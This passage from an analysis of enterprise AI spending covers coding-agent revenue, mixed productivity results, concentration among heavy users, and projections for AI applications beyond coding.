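Osmonbekov also repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. That would be almost a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. Either the story is exaggerated, or one customer's mistake can noticeably raise Anthropic's revenue.

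The results of this spending are mixed. *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (Gross, 2026) describes a McKinsey report from September that found most large companies were exceeding their AI budgets. Only a quarter said that coding agents had meaningfully sped up their product development. In 30% of companies, productivity fell after teams began to use agents. One likely reason is that people have to review what the agents write. Shopify's chief executive complains of "slop grenades", AI-made code and emails that create more work for the people who receive them.

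In McKinsey's August survey, about 20% of respondents said running costs had constrained their use of AI, but most still planned to invest more.

The biggest risk is probably that coding revenue depends on heavy users. In Jellyfish's data, the median user spent about $71 in May, so the half of users who spent least accounted for at most 14% of spending. The top 1% accounted for at least 10%. A company could halve its heaviest users' budgets without upsetting most of its developers. But revenue could also grow if ordinary developers learn to use agents as heavy users do. Agents working on their own submit only about 2% of proposed code changes at the median company, but by April they submitted 35% or more at the most advanced tenth of companies.

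### Signs of spread

Coding agents may already be doing a lot of other work. An agent that can write and run a program can also rename a thousand invoices, combine twelve spreadsheets or check a list of suppliers against a database. The office worker who asks for this may never look at the code. If they use Claude Code or Codex, what they pay counts as coding revenue, so some of the $34 billion is probably for work that isn't software engineering.

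Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* describes coding as the proving ground for agents and "just the beginning", with research, customer service and financial planning to follow. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast, and nobody has yet published the figure needed to test it, which is the share of agents' tasks unrelated to software. Anthropic lists barriers similar to Madrona's. 46% of the business leaders it surveyed named connecting agents to existing systems, and 42% named access to good data.

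There is better evidence that coding tools are changing what companies outside the software industry buy. In McKinsey's August survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A manufacturer that builds its own stock-control program pays for tokens instead of a licence. AI can therefore spread into warehouses and finance departments that don't buy AI products of their own. But if companies stop buying finished software, the makers of other professional tools may lose customers to coding tools.

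AI use is also spreading among large companies. The share of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations who said they were using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Tan estimates that 29% of the 500 largest American companies are paying customers of a leading AI start-up. OpenAI reports that only 27% of ChatGPT's business users work in technology. These figures show that customers outside technology will pay for AI, but not that they will ever pay as much as programmers' employers do.

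Spending on AI for healthcare, customer success and sales is growing quickly, but so far it has not followed coding's path. Businesses spend $3.7 billion a year on healthcare AI, a little less than the $4.4 billion they spent on coding tools in 2025. Spending on coding tools then grew 7.7-fold in a year. If healthcare were following about a year behind, its growth should now be speeding up towards that rate, but it grew only about 2.5-fold over the past year. Customer success and sales came closer to coding's growth rate in SaaStr's figures, but from smaller starting points.

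Spending on applications other than coding tools and chatbots is $18.3 billion a year and grew 2.7-fold over the past year. At that pace it would reach about $360 billion a year by September 2029. That is more than the $321 billion a year needed to repay the 2026 data centres, although their owners would receive only part of it. Young markets seldom keep growing that fast for three more years. If the growth rate instead halves each year, from 170% to 85% and so on, spending would reach only about $58 billion a year by then.
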